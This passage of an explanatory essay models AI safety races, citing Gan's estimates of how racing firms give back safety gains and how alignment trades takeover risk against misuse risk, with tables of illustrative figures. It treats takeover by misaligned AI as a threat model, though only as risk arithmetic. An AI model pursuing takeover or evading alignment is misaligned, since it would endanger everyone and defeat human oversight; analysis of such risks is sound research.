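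But safety research can also raise the total risk. Suppose safety still advances at half speed and the risk from racing is 8 per cent a year, so that the firms can sustain pacing and run no risk. Researchers then find a way to make systems that have advanced faster than safety less deadly, and the risk from racing falls to 3 per cent. Racing then becomes more attractive than pacing, and neither firm will hold back for long. The risk of disaster rises from zero to 3 per cent a year, or about 26 per cent over ten years.

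The effect occurs only if the firms start close enough to the line between pacing themselves and racing for the improvement to take them across it. If they were already racing, the same discovery would only have made the race safer. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do, and only a high risk rules out racing.

Gan assumes that three companies are already racing and estimates how much of a safety gain they would give back. A company in his model accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the accumulated danger by enough to make up for later profits and a smaller chance of winning the market. Each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, so it demands a cut of about 8.3 per cent for each month of delay. Under a rule that bound all three, a cut of only 0.25 per cent would be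 enough.

When safety research becomes more productive, another month of delay removes less danger because less remains. The companies therefore spend more of their computing power on research and finish sooner. The table gives the risk of a catastrophe while AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old speed | Risk after companies speed up | Share of the gain lost |
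|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% | 29% |

Racing cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain, so more productive safety research still reduces risk considerably. In the last row, the companies have put everything except their fixed safety spending into research, so they cannot speed up further. This resembles the limit on performance in Trager's model.

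The 75 per cent starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls his numbers illustrative. He also takes the catastrophe to mean misalignment, so the table leaves out any increase in misuse.

Judging by the same model, voluntary audits would not slow the race. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. If such measures raised the share of computing power that every company uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, Gan calculates that risk would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. With a common limit on research as well, it would fall to about 4 per cent.

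### Adding takeover risk to misuse risk

The race models mostly concern accidents and takeover, while Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are also concerned that alignment may increase misuse. If t is the risk of takeover, m is now the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the two are independent, the risk of at least one is

1 − (1 − t) × (1 − m)

Suppose alignment cuts takeover risk from 10 to 1 per cent but doubles misuse risk from 2 to 4 per cent. Total risk falls from about 12 to about 5 per cent. Misuse risk would have to reach about 11 per cent, more than five times its starting level, to cancel the gain.

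The result changes if takeover risk starts at only 1 per cent. If alignment cuts it by the same factor, to 0.1 per cent, takeover risk falls by only 0.9 percentage points. The same doubling of misuse risk then raises total risk from about 3 to about 4 per cent. An increase in misuse risk to 2.9 per cent would be enough to cancel the gain.

| | Takeover risk | Misuse risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
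| High starting risk, before alignment | 10% | 2% | 11.8% |
| High starting risk, after alignment | 1% | 4% | 5.0% |
| The same, with 30% of the takeover gain lost to racing | 3.7% | 4% | 7.6% |
| Low starting risk, before alignment | 1% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Low starting risk, after alignment | 0.1% | 4% | 4.1% |

These figures are invented, but people's real views would put them in different rows. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent for a catastrophe, and a forecasting group that put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100. Someone who accepts estimates like these should expect alignment to reduce total risk unless it increases misuse several times over. Who will control an obedient system is a much greater concern for people who think takeover is very unlikely.

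Takeover and misuse may also differ in severity. If a takeover would kill everyone and a typical act of misuse would do a tenth as much harm, alignment would be worthwhile even from the low starting risk, because it would reduce the expected harm from the equivalent of a 1.2% risk of takeover to that of a 0.5% risk. If misuse meant a permanent worldwide dictatorship, the two might be closer in severity, and the low starting risk would again count against alignment.

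Alignment also does not necessarily double the risk of misuse. If refusals and access limits kept that risk at 2 per cent, total risk would fall from 3.0 to 2.1 per cent even with the low starting risk.
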